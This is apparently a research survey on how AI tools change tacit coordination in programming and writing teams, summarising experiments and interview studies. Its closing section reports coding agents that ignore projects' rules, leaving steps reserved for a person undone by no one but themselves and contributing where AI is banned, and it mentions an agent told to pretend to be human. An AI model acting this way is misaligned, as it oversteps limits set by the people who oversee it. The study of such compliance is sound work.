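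CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested different ways of dividing 14 closely linked tasks between agents. A team that worked in sequence, with an explicit agreement at the handover, passed eight. A single agent passed five, and teams that worked in parallel passed two or three. With so few tasks, the ranking could change, but taking turns removes the need to guess what a partner is doing at that moment.

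Programmers still need tacit knowledge both before and after they delegate a task. They have to know which constraints to mention, and the clarification spiral begins when they leave out one that seems too obvious to say. Afterwards, they need to understand the code well enough to judge it, which was where the students with the agent were weakest. A working page may be enough for a small personal website, but on a system that a team will maintain for ten years, someone has to notice when a change works but goes against the design. If developers also ask their colleagues less often because they have an agent, fewer of them will learn the design well enough to notice.

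### What developers want from an agent

Developers' instructions show that they want more than correct code. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, studied 91 files in which engineers at a large technology company had written rules for a coding agent. The files contained about 1,300 rules, as estimated from a sample. Many spelled out habits that a human colleague would pick up from the code, such as looking for an existing helper function before writing a new one. Another rule gave the style of the surrounding code precedence over general style guides.

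The engineers also wanted the agent to ask for help when it was stuck, remember corrections and make only the changes they had requested, but some rules required it to infer what the user meant from the context. A human colleague has to balance the same demands, and learns how much inference a particular team wants by occasionally getting it wrong.

Dong, Sampath and colleagues also interviewed 15 expert engineers and asked them to compare what they expected of an agent with what they expected of a junior developer. They conclude that these expectations change as agents improve and depend on the work. The behaviour engineers want for a quick prototype differs from what they want when changing a system that customers rely on.

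*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, by Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (November 2026), describes how the division of work has shifted. They first studied the writings of four respected programmers who were early adopters of coding agents. In 2025, these programmers let agents do much of the coding but decided on the architecture themselves and took responsibility for the result. A survey of developers in 2026 found that agents were much more involved, but people were still accountable.

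The survey also asked developers what they meant by collaborating with an agent. Most often, they divided the work into steps for the person, the agent or both together, and set conditions for each. Some expressed personal preferences without giving an engineering reason, and others saw collaboration as covering the whole development process. Ververs and colleagues present these as possible views, not as estimates of how common each is among developers in general.

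They expect the differences to cause friction within teams. One developer may think that only people should choose the architecture, while a colleague lets an agent propose it and accepts the result. If the two never discuss this, they may discover the disagreement only when one reviews the other's code, after other parts of the program already depend on it.

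## What changes when people write and develop ideas with an AI partner?

Co-authors can't run tests to find out whether a change works, as programmers can, so they depend more on one another's judgement. They have to settle who may rewrite whose sentences, how blunt criticism should be and what voice the piece should have, often without discussing it.

*Write Here, Write Now!* (Birnholtz, Steinhardt and Pavese) illustrates how co-writing can go wrong with a fictional pair of academics based on real cases. Alex drafts a literature review and Chris agrees to edit it. Chris makes many small changes, including some to passages that Alex thought gave the piece its character. The word processor records what Chris changed but not why, and Alex is upset.

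### Editing another person's words

In late 2011, Birnholtz and his co-authors tested how such edits affect people, with 50 pairs of strangers at a US university. Each person wrote a short essay on one side of a dispute about who owned photographs that an ape or monkey had taken with a stolen camera. The partners then had 10 minutes to improve each other's essays and 15 minutes to write a joint summary, both working in the same document at once.

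The more someone edited a partner's essay, the less the partner liked the task (a correlation of −.34), although the partner's opinion of the editor was no lower. People often suggested small edits instead of making them, even when editing would have been quicker, and one person who did remove a comma explained why. During the joint writing, someone told their partner to "feel free to change whatever i write in the intro", and another apologised for being "so controlling". People who sent more messages at this stage were also better liked by their partners. These are only correlations, and a weak essay may both need more editing and be less enjoyable to write.

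How freely people edit also depends on how well they know each other. *AnchoredAI* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Birnholtz and Ibara in which co-authors who lacked trust often preferred to comment, while trusted collaborators were more likely to change the text themselves. An unexplained edit that seems normal from an old colleague could therefore seem rude from a stranger.

### Agents in a shared document

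Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, avoided this problem by letting agents comment on a document but not edit it. Fourteen teams used these agents in their own writing projects for a week. Team members could create an agent by describing its role and skills, and everyone on the team could use it.

The teams fitted the agents into their existing habits and did not treat them as team members. People readily used a colleague's agent but rarely changed its description, which they regarded as the colleague's territory. "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda," one participant said. Some also worried that an agent would not match their style.

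People accepted unrequested advice much less often than advice someone had asked for. Agents added 376 comments while carrying out set tasks, such as reviewing the whole document, but people accepted only 16 suggestions from these comments. They accepted 136 suggestions made in reply to a person's comment. Replies appeared where someone was already working, whereas a review could scatter comments throughout the text. One participant felt they were dealing with the agents more than with their partner, even though the two people were on a video call together.

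Many co-authors use AI privately, which makes it harder for their partners to follow what they are doing. In *Show Me Your Prompts!*, Joshi and Yeh (2026) asked eight pairs of people who knew each other to write essays with an AI assistant under four conditions. The partner saw either nothing of the writer's AI use, a label marking AI text, the finished prompt, or the prompt as the writer typed it. Participants' median ratings of how well they could follow their partner's thinking were 2, 3, 6 and 7 out of 7, respectively.

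Every participant ranked seeing nothing third or fourth, but half said they felt uncomfortable showing their own prompts, and one feared looking stupid. The label could also backfire by making readers suspicious without helping them judge the text. Participants may have wanted more information than they would at work, because during the experiment they had to sit and watch their partner write.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

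These studies of shared documents did not measure whether AI improved the writing. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, writing the text and choosing or generating a picture for each one. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could see the shared workspace, chat, edit the text and change the picture, but only its human partner could submit the finished advertisement.

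The teams produced 11,024 advertisements, and a separate group of 1,168 people rated them. The table shows how working with the agent differed from working with a person.

| | Difference with an AI partner |
|---|---:|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Text quality (1 to 7) | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality (1 to 7) | 0.14 lower |
| Messages each person sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
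| Share of social and emotional messages | 19% lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text the partner wrote | 58%, against 50% in human pairs |

Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, so these differences must come from the kind of partner people had. The AI teams were ahead only per person, since a person and an agent submitted 5.8 advertisements on average and two people together submitted 7.6. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show how much of that lead came from the agent's help and how much from the time two people lost in coordinating.

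The human pairs may have scored lower on text quality partly because they left more of the text unfinished. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and AI teams were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each part. Ju and Aral also instructed the agent to consult its partner before every action, so some of the extra messages were probably replies to its questions.

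The agent's instructions told it to pretend to be human, but 94.5 per cent of the people who worked with it identified it as an AI afterwards. They tended to give it directions, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk, while people in human pairs apologised for delays and discussed whether blue or green would look better. People seemed to hand over more work once they had seen that the agent was capable. Its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the three minutes after someone first praised its work, but praise had no such effect in human pairs.

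Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Those made with the agent did about as well as those made by two people, with no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or how long readers spent on the report. Advertisements with better text attracted more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the agent's effect on the text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent, which adds one or two clicks to the roughly 150 per 100,000 appearances.

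### When friendly talk goes with better work

Ju and Aral's most relevant result for tacit coordination is that people who devoted more of their messages to interpersonal talk (friendly remarks and expressions of feeling) submitted more advertisements in human pairs but slightly fewer in human-AI pairs. In the human-AI pairs, their advertisements also had lower ratings for both text and images. Ju and Aral used a language model to separate interpersonal messages from task-oriented ones, which were about the advertisements or how to proceed.

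If two people each send 20 messages and one sends two more interpersonal messages than the other, their shares of interpersonal messages differ by ten percentage points. In human pairs, a share ten points higher was associated with 0.42 more advertisements per person. With the agent, it was associated with about 0.06 fewer, which could easily be chance. The relationship with text quality was clearer but also small, at about 0.04 points lower on the seven-point scale.

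Ju and Aral did not assign anyone to be friendly or businesslike, so this part of the study can't show that the way people talked changed their results. Friendly talk may help two people work together, but a pair whose work is going well may also have more time and reason to be friendly. Someone who chats with the agent may be less interested in the task, or may still be trying to find out whether the partner is human.

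In human pairs, the share of messages about the task also fell, from 41 per cent in the first third of the session to 31 per cent in the last, while in human-AI pairs it stayed at about 55 per cent. Perhaps the human partners had worked out how to divide the job and no longer needed to discuss it, much as the drone crews with human pilots asked fewer questions with practice. Or they may have run out of ideas. If tacit coordination explains the fall, it could also explain why human pairs that talked more about the task produced less, because those pairs would not yet have found a way of working together.

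### A day of product development

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 experienced professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Of these, 776 completed all the surveys. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

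They spent a day in 2024 on a real problem from their own part of the business. They proposed five ideas, chose one and developed it. Experts rated the proposals without knowing how each had been produced. The table gives quality and emotion scores as differences, in standard deviations, from the scores of people working alone without AI.

| | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Proposals in the top tenth |
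|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The average quality of proposals was only 0.15 higher for pairs with AI than for pairs without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, but their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant either.

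The researchers use these figures to estimate how far AI replaced a colleague. AI raised quality by 0.37 for people working alone and by 0.15 for pairs, about 40 per cent as much. They suggest that 40 per cent of the gain for people working alone came from help with individual work, and the other 60 per cent from help that a colleague would otherwise give. They call the calculation only indicative. If raters seldom give a one-day proposal very high marks, AI would also add less to pairs' scores simply because pairs start higher.

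AI also helped people think beyond their own field. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff ideas about the market, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Among staff who did not regularly develop products, working in pairs without AI hardly improved the quality of proposals, but one person with AI did about as well as a pair that included someone more experienced in the work.

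The Procter & Gamble professionals felt more enthusiastic and less anxious with AI, unlike the people in the Nintendo experiment, who distrusted their automated partner and may have made less effort. The two studies used different software in different circumstances. The professionals had joined the workshop to learn about generative AI, and those who used it had an hour's training first. Novelty may partly explain their good mood, and the surveys covered only that day.

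Human pairs without AI were better at recognising their best idea. They chose it about half the time, compared with 37 per cent for individuals and pairs who used AI. Picking at random from five ideas would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may agree too readily, whereas a colleague raises objections, and that people may understand ideas less deeply when AI helped to produce them. The AI groups still chose better ideas on average because the five they chose from were better.

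### When everyone consults the same model

Bringing people's ideas closer together can also be a loss. Ju and Aral measured how similar the advertisements were by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged these lists for all the advertisements in a group, and calculated how far each one was from the average:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the text and the group average

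Advertisements made with the agent were more alike than those made by human pairs. They were 0.094 closer to their group's average, on a measure where a text that points in exactly the same direction as the average has a distance of 0. People who let the agent write more of the text also produced more typical advertisements. Missing headlines and descriptions may have made some of the human pairs' advertisements look more unusual than they were, but Ju and Aral cite earlier research that found a similar loss of diversity when people wrote with language models.

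Ju and Aral's results don't establish their claim that AI teams whose messages were mostly about the task avoided this loss. They found no significant relationship between how people talked and how varied their texts were, but that doesn't show that the more task-focused teams' texts were as varied as those of human pairs.

The same tendency can be useful or harmful, depending on what an organisation wants. At Procter & Gamble, it helped specialists take account of a field they did not know well. But a company that asks 50 people for ideas wants them to differ, and may get many versions of the same idea if all 50 use the same model. None of them would notice, because each proposal may look fresh to the person who made it. AI did not shrink the gap in quality between the best and worst of each person's or pair's five ideas, but that gap does not measure how closely their ideas resembled everyone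 else's.

### Is the combination better than either partner alone?

Neither experiment tested the AI alone, so it is unclear how much the people added through their questions and choices. Many of the Procter & Gamble professionals kept more than three-quarters of the chatbot's sentences in their final proposals.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. They distinguish between whether AI improves a person's performance and whether the pair does better than either would alone. Suppose a person scores 60 on a task, the AI scores 80, and together they score 75. The AI has helped the person, but it would have scored higher alone.

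Across 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were clearest in decisions, while combinations gained when creating content. The combination usually beat both partners when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images.

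*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them included in that earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI alone. Results were better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

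Conversation may sometimes let a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people answered 55.5 per cent correctly and GPT-4o answered 71 per cent, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. In separate experiments, people who received AI advice but could not reply did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

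### Is the social side of teamwork unnecessary with an AI?

One way to read these results is that rapport is extra work people have to do with each other but not with an AI partner. An agent doesn't take offence at a heavy edit, so nobody needs to phrase a criticism as a suggestion or explain a missing comma. Ju and Aral take roughly this view, arguing that people do better with an AI when they stop treating it like a person and concentrate on the task.

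But experiments that give strangers short tasks may miss much of what rapport does. The human pairs in Ju and Aral's experiment had 40 minutes together, and those at Procter & Gamble had a day and mostly did not know each other. They had little time to learn each other's strengths, develop a shorthand or become confident enough to edit freely. They also had little reason to build a relationship that would soon end. Even so, the human pairs that talked more about things other than the task produced more, so friendly talk was probably not just wasted time.

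"Social" can mean being friendly to a partner or understanding what the partner knows, and separating the two makes it easier to weigh the two readings. Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs in people's prompts that they were considering what the AI knew or needed to be told. People who did this more were better at working with the AI, but no better at solving problems alone. When the same person did it more than usual, the AI's answers were also better. This part of the study is correlational too, and answering test questions differs from writing together. But it suggests that people still need to consider what their partner knows, as they do with colleagues, even if they don't need to be friendly to the AI.

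Riedl and Weidmann also think that people adapted to the models but the models did not adapt to them. That would limit what a person could gain from building a relationship with such an AI, however long they worked together. Two people who write a second piece together can start with what they learned from the first, including which sentences the other will defend. The 50 per cent advantage Ju and Aral found comes from a first meeting, when human partners know least about each other. It may shrink as human partners get to know each other, unless the person working with the agent improves just as quickly.

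## Does AI weaken tacit coordination among the people in a team?

Colleagues who write or program together increasingly each have their own AI, which the others may never see. In Joshi and Yeh's experiment, co-authors could hardly follow a partner's thinking when the partner used AI out of their sight. A team could lose some of its tacit coordination this way even if nobody treats the AI as a teammate, because its members know less about one another.

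### Guessing how much a partner relies on AI

Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, followed 103 pairs of students who had chosen their own partners and spent a month building a computer game for an introductory programming course. The pairs met for supervised pair-programming sessions and otherwise worked remotely on shared code. Three times during the project, each student estimated the percentage of their own programming that involved AI, and the percentage of their partner's.

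From these two figures, Graf and colleagues calculated a score, z, for each student. It was positive if the student claimed to use AI more than the partner and negative if the student claimed to use it less. They then added the partners' scores and ignored the sign of the result:

misalignment = |z_A + z_B|

Suppose Anna says she uses AI for 60 per cent of her work and guesses 30 per cent for Ben. If Ben agrees, his score is as far below zero as hers is above it, and the sum is zero. If Ben thinks he is the heavier user, both scores are positive and the sum is large. The sum measures disagreement about who relies on AI more, so a pair could score zero and still be wrong about how much each person uses AI.

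The share of pairs that disagreed substantially fell from 24 per cent at the start to 14 per cent near the end. But a quarter of the pairs came to disagree more over the month, despite meeting in person.

Students also rated how often they and their partner used AI for tasks such as debugging or writing tests. Their ratings of their partner were similar to their ratings of themselves, with a typical correlation of .73. After Graf and colleagues removed the effect of this projection, students' ratings of their partners correlated with the partners' own reports at only .16 in the middle of the project and .23 near the end. Midway, students also underestimated how often their partners had AI write a whole feature and overestimated how often their partners asked it about programming principles.

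Pairs that disagreed more at the start had slightly lower project scores (a correlation of −.20), but later disagreement did not predict the score. The relationship was strongest among pairs that did poorly on an earlier programming test. For them, an increase of 0.2 on the misalignment measure was associated with a project score about three points lower out of 100. The same increase made almost no difference for pairs that did well on the test.

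Graf and colleagues suggest that early misjudgements matter because partners divide the work early on. But talking rarely might lead pairs both to misjudge each other and to build a worse game, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also relies on students' own reports of their AI use. Its evidence that partners know little about each other's AI use is stronger than its evidence that this ignorance lowers their scores.

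### When polished work stops being evidence

Coding agents can hide differences in programmers' skill, and AI has a similar effect on written work. A clear report used to be evidence of effort and understanding, but with AI anyone can produce a polished one with little effort.

Suppose half the reports a manager receives are careful. Without AI, 90 per cent of the careful reports and 20 per cent of the careless ones look polished, so a polished report has an 82 per cent chance of being careful (0.90 ÷ 1.10). If AI raises these figures to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance falls to 51 per cent, and the manager can learn almost nothing from the polish about whether a report is careful. A speech model's "mm-hm" creates a similar problem if the model says it whether or not it has understood the speaker.

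For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 others. They asked what people considered good and bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them. Of the 991 people who gave usable answers, 149 complained about unreviewed output, or about stock phrases and formatting that they took as a sign that nobody had read the text. Choudhuri and colleagues call this search for traces of human attention "the forensics of care". It isn't very reliable, since people may keep or remove an AI's phrasing regardless of how carefully they checked the work. One respondent described polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another said that after receiving such work they would be on guard with anything else from that person.

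Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38 per cent had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work. These workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. People passed on poor work before AI too, so the survey doesn't show how much AI has added to the problem.

A small pilot at Microsoft suggests how the problem can arise within a team. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Members of all three teams said they struggled to take in what the tools produced. In one team, an AI-drafted summary had so many unexplained acronyms that other members found it hard to understand. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. They saw the teams accept one result and modify five, and recorded no decision about the other 27, although they may have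 missed some. The pilot had no comparison group without AI or with more time, so the deadline may explain much of this. Still, when asked what they would change, the teams wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

### What people now expect of colleagues

The Microsoft employees' answers amount to a list of duties for anyone who passes on AI-supported work. The table shows how many of the 991 respondents mentioned each of several of these duties.

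| Duty | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to answer for it | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the checking and cutting to the recipient | 18.9% |
| Challenge the AI's answers | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Don't automate personal messages or use AI to profile colleagues | 5.9% |
| Say what you checked | 4.8% |

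People answered in their own words, so a low figure means that few thought of a duty, not that the rest rejected it. The most common duty would have sounded odd a few years ago, when nobody had to ask a colleague to read their own report before sending it, because they had read it while writing it. Now people can send a report that AI wrote without reading it, so teams may have to state a norm they used to take for granted.

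Teammates may not agree on whether or how to disclose AI use. About 5 per cent of respondents saw no special duty to disclose it, or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite research in which people who disclosed their AI use lost others' trust or seemed less competent, which gives people a reason not to disclose it. A warning alone didn't satisfy everyone. One respondent felt that a colleague was subcontracting the work by sending AI-generated text with a request to verify it.

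The survey also asked 732 people how important 75 qualities were in a human co-worker, and asked 802 others the same about an AI. People rated it more important for an AI than for a human to have relevant knowledge ready, show its sources and uncertainty, and not simply agree with them. They rated taking responsibility for the result, sharing credit and handling conflict as more important in a human. Respondents disagreed most about three things they might want from an AI.

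- **Warmth.** One person valued an AI that let them work without feeling judged. Another worried that artificial warmth would blur the line between real care and a substitute.
- **Initiative.** Some wanted an AI to notice a need before anyone asked, but others wanted it to wait. One had to do "damage control" after an AI acted too early.
- **Ownership.** Some wanted an AI to take responsibility for its work, while others thought it had no standing to do so. When people explained their ratings of an AI on accountability and related qualities, 59 per cent of the explanations said that accountability had to stay with humans.

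These are stated preferences from one company, which sells AI tools, and people may behave differently with a real colleague or agent. But the preferences suggest a division of labour in which AI keeps track of the work and people deal with one another. One interviewee feared that AI could make dealing with colleagues harder, because people who get used to an agreeable AI may start to mistake ordinary disagreement for rudeness.

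### Questions that no longer reach a colleague

Many people say they now take their questions to AI first. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies. An intern described asking AI instead of colleagues and working mostly alone. A test team lead with 14 years' experience saw less of the exchange that people used to learn from. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports similar accounts from the company's engineers, one of whom said that junior people "don't come to me with questions as often". Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration*, found that software engineering students often consulted AI before asking their teammates, and so collaborated less directly.

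When someone asks a colleague a question, both can learn things beyond the answer. Suppose a new developer asks why payments keep failing on the test server. The developer finds out who knows about payments, which adds to the team's transactive memory. The colleague finds out what the developer is working on and doesn't yet understand, and may mention that the team plans to replace the payment system next month. If two more people ask the same question that week, the colleague may realise that the server has a fault. If the developer asked an AI instead, it might explain the error just as well and faster, but the colleague would learn nothing about the developer or the server.

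The interviews can't show how often this happens. People may misremember how much they used to talk, and remote work or a change of team could also have reduced their conversations. *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2025) relied less on long-term memory because it questioned developers during the day and at the end of it, as well as in interviews and a survey. According to RDEL's newsletter summary of the study, *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, developers are taking routine questions to AI, and their remaining conversations are more about clarifying, reasoning together and weighing alternatives. Developers still wanted colleagues for mentoring, social contact and project-specific knowledge. They also wanted them because a colleague would raise several points of view, while AI tends to give one consolidated answer.

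That sounds good for experienced developers, who still have the interesting conversations without the interruptions. It may be worse for newcomers, because the others get to know them through their routine questions.

People also learn from colleagues without asking questions. Fung, an engineering head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that work on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had started to feel lonely because everyone was working with their own agents. The team began holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches, where people show one another how they use Claude Code. Fung said she learned something every time she watched someone work.

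### When an AI's words enter the conversation

AI can also influence what colleagues say to one another. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) calls this influence a "social forcefield" and reports two randomised experiments that measured it.

In one study, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. Half had a version instructed to be warm, which often wrote "sorry", and half had a formal version, which often wrote "regarding". Afterwards, each person discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, each of their utterances contained 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used and 2.79 that a chatbot from the other group had used. Riedl and colleagues included the second figure to allow for words that anyone would use when discussing complaints.

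The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five utterances. The experiment shows that an AI's wording can carry over into a later conversation, but because the interviewer was not a teammate, it doesn't show that a team will adopt that wording.

The other experiment used real teams but a much simpler AI. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over a video call, while an assistant played recorded messages at set times. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or pointless ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. Just after a message, teams' use of the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points overall, and by 15 points when the voice was human and the hints useful. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77 per cent of participants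 did not consider it part of the team.

With useful hints, members reported similar levels of agreement about strategy whichever voice they heard. With poor hints, a human voice seemed to disrupt that agreement, and members seldom said "we". A robotic voice with poor hints seemed to bring them closer together, perhaps because it gave them an outsider to unite against. These findings are tentative because each condition had only five teams and pronouns are a rough measure of cohesion.

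The shift in attention is better established and could help or harm. A good hint gets everyone working on the same thing, but a misleading one can get them all working on the wrong thing. In a group with a hidden profile, an AI that keeps raising what everyone already knows could leave even less time for what only one member knows. Riedl and colleagues accept that written instructions would probably influence a team in a similar way. They are concerned because a team can review an instruction sheet in advance but can't review everything a language model will say.

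### Can AI bring colleagues together?

Some people report that AI improves their conversations with colleagues. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms were divided about its effect on teamwork, but one found discussions more effective after exploring an unfamiliar topic with a chatbot. An interviewee in the Microsoft study, who used to need specialists from other fields to explain their work slowly, now follows about 90 per cent of what a specialist says and asks an AI about the rest. Another interviewee praised a tool that identified the teams and people connected with a problem. Such a tool could strengthen transactive memory by sending people to the right colleague.

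Some of the teams Ribeiro and colleagues studied also consult AI together. During a discussion, someone opens a chatbot and the group considers its answer. Everyone then knows what the person asked, which they wouldn't if the person had asked in a private chat.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* gives stronger evidence that AI can bridge gaps between fields. In its randomised experiment at Procter & Gamble, AI brought technical and commercial specialists' proposals closer together. However, a specialist who can cover a colleague's field with AI also has less reason to talk to that colleague, so better-balanced proposals don't necessarily mean that people coordinate better.

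It is also unclear whether people use the time AI saves them to interact with colleagues. The Microsoft interviewees said AI saved them time but also removed some of the exchanges through which they had formed relationships. One said that connection now "had to become intentional". An intern in Ribeiro's study thought taking basic questions to AI was a kindness to busier colleagues, while the Anthropic engineer who received fewer questions from juniors found it sad to need colleagues less. People notice the saved time immediately, but a senior colleague may take months to notice that they no longer know what the junior can do.

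## Can explicit rules, signals and training make up for what is missing?

When people can no longer pick up what they need to know from one another, or never could from a machine, teams can try to supply it deliberately. They can write down their habits, use software that shows what it is doing, or practise with that software. Researchers were working on this problem long before today's language models.

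### What a machine needs in order to work on a team

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) say that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to work towards common goals and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out has to let the others know. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. Klein and colleagues thought that no machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter such an agreement, and they set designers ten challenges for getting closer.

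Two years earlier, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had named two basic requirements: people must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) added predictability as a third requirement and matched eight of the ten challenges to the three.

| Requirement | Challenges for the machine |
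|---|---|
| Observability: partners can see each other's relevant status and knowledge | Reveal its status and intentions; interpret others' signals; help direct attention |
| Predictability: partners can rely on what the other will do | Keep to the Basic Compact; model others' intentions and actions; act predictably |
| Directability: partners can influence what the other does | Accept direction; negotiate goals |
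| Not matched to one requirement | Plan collaboratively; keep the cost of coordination down |

In Johnson and colleagues' method, a designer goes through a job step by step and notes who can do each step and who could help. Some help is necessary, as when a robot can't lift a heavy object alone, and some is optional, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional help. They warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so a machine should reveal only what the partners need to help each other.

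### Writing the conventions down

Programmers now often write their conventions in a plain-text instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which is kept with the project's code. Coding agents load it at the start of each session, so it can replace some of what a newcomer learns by watching colleagues and being corrected. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that 85 per cent of projects had rules about workflow and 79 per cent had rules about the agent's own behaviour. About half told the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished.

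These files have had little measurable effect on whether agents complete their tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the file that each project's developers had written. The agents succeeded slightly more often with the file, but chance could explain the difference. They also cost up to 19 per cent more to run, because they explored and tested more. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents failed because of engineering mistakes, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have given them. But the study used only 17 tasks, so it could have missed even a large effect.

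Both studies counted a task as solved if the code passed a set of tests, and tests seldom check whether code follows a team's habits. The files changed the agents' behaviour much more than their scores. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included the sort of warning a colleague would give a newcomer, that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Anthropic's Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished almost a quarter sooner, though this result covers only five tasks and may be due to chance.

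Agents also follow some rules much better than others. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check 6,541 changes by agents in 268 projects against the projects' instructions. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. A team may not realise which of its rules the agent ignores, because the instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent has followed it (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026).

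### One rule and its exceptions

Suppose the members of a software team never change a colleague's module (a self-contained part of the program) without talking to that colleague first. One of them adds this line to the instruction file: "Do not edit a module that belongs to someone else without contacting its owner."

Anyone who had worked on the team for a year would know when the rule "have a word with a module's owner before changing it" doesn't apply. Nobody expects a message before a spelling mistake is fixed, or before a change the owner asked for. If the payment page fails at three in the morning, whoever is awake fixes it and tells the owner later that morning. One owner has moved to another team, so people ask the developer who last worked on that module instead. What counts as "a word" also depends on the change. People wait for an answer before changing how a module works, but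 send only a quick note if they are renaming something.

An agent that took the line literally would write to 30 people before renaming a function that 30 modules use, and would leave a broken payment page unfixed until its owner woke up. If it read the line loosely, it might message the owner and make the change ten seconds later. The team can add exceptions to the file, but then it has to define what counts as an emergency and keep the list of owners up to date.

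The agent may also ignore the rule. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on 106 real tasks from 49 open-source projects that have written rules for AI contributions. Some of these rules add a step, such as running checks or disclosing the use of AI. Others require the agent to hold back, either by leaving a step to a person or by not contributing at all. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The last column shows compliance after the researchers told the agents which rule they had broken and gave them one chance to correct their work.

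| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in the instruction file | After one correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | no result | 0–33% |
| Refuse to contribute where the project bans AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

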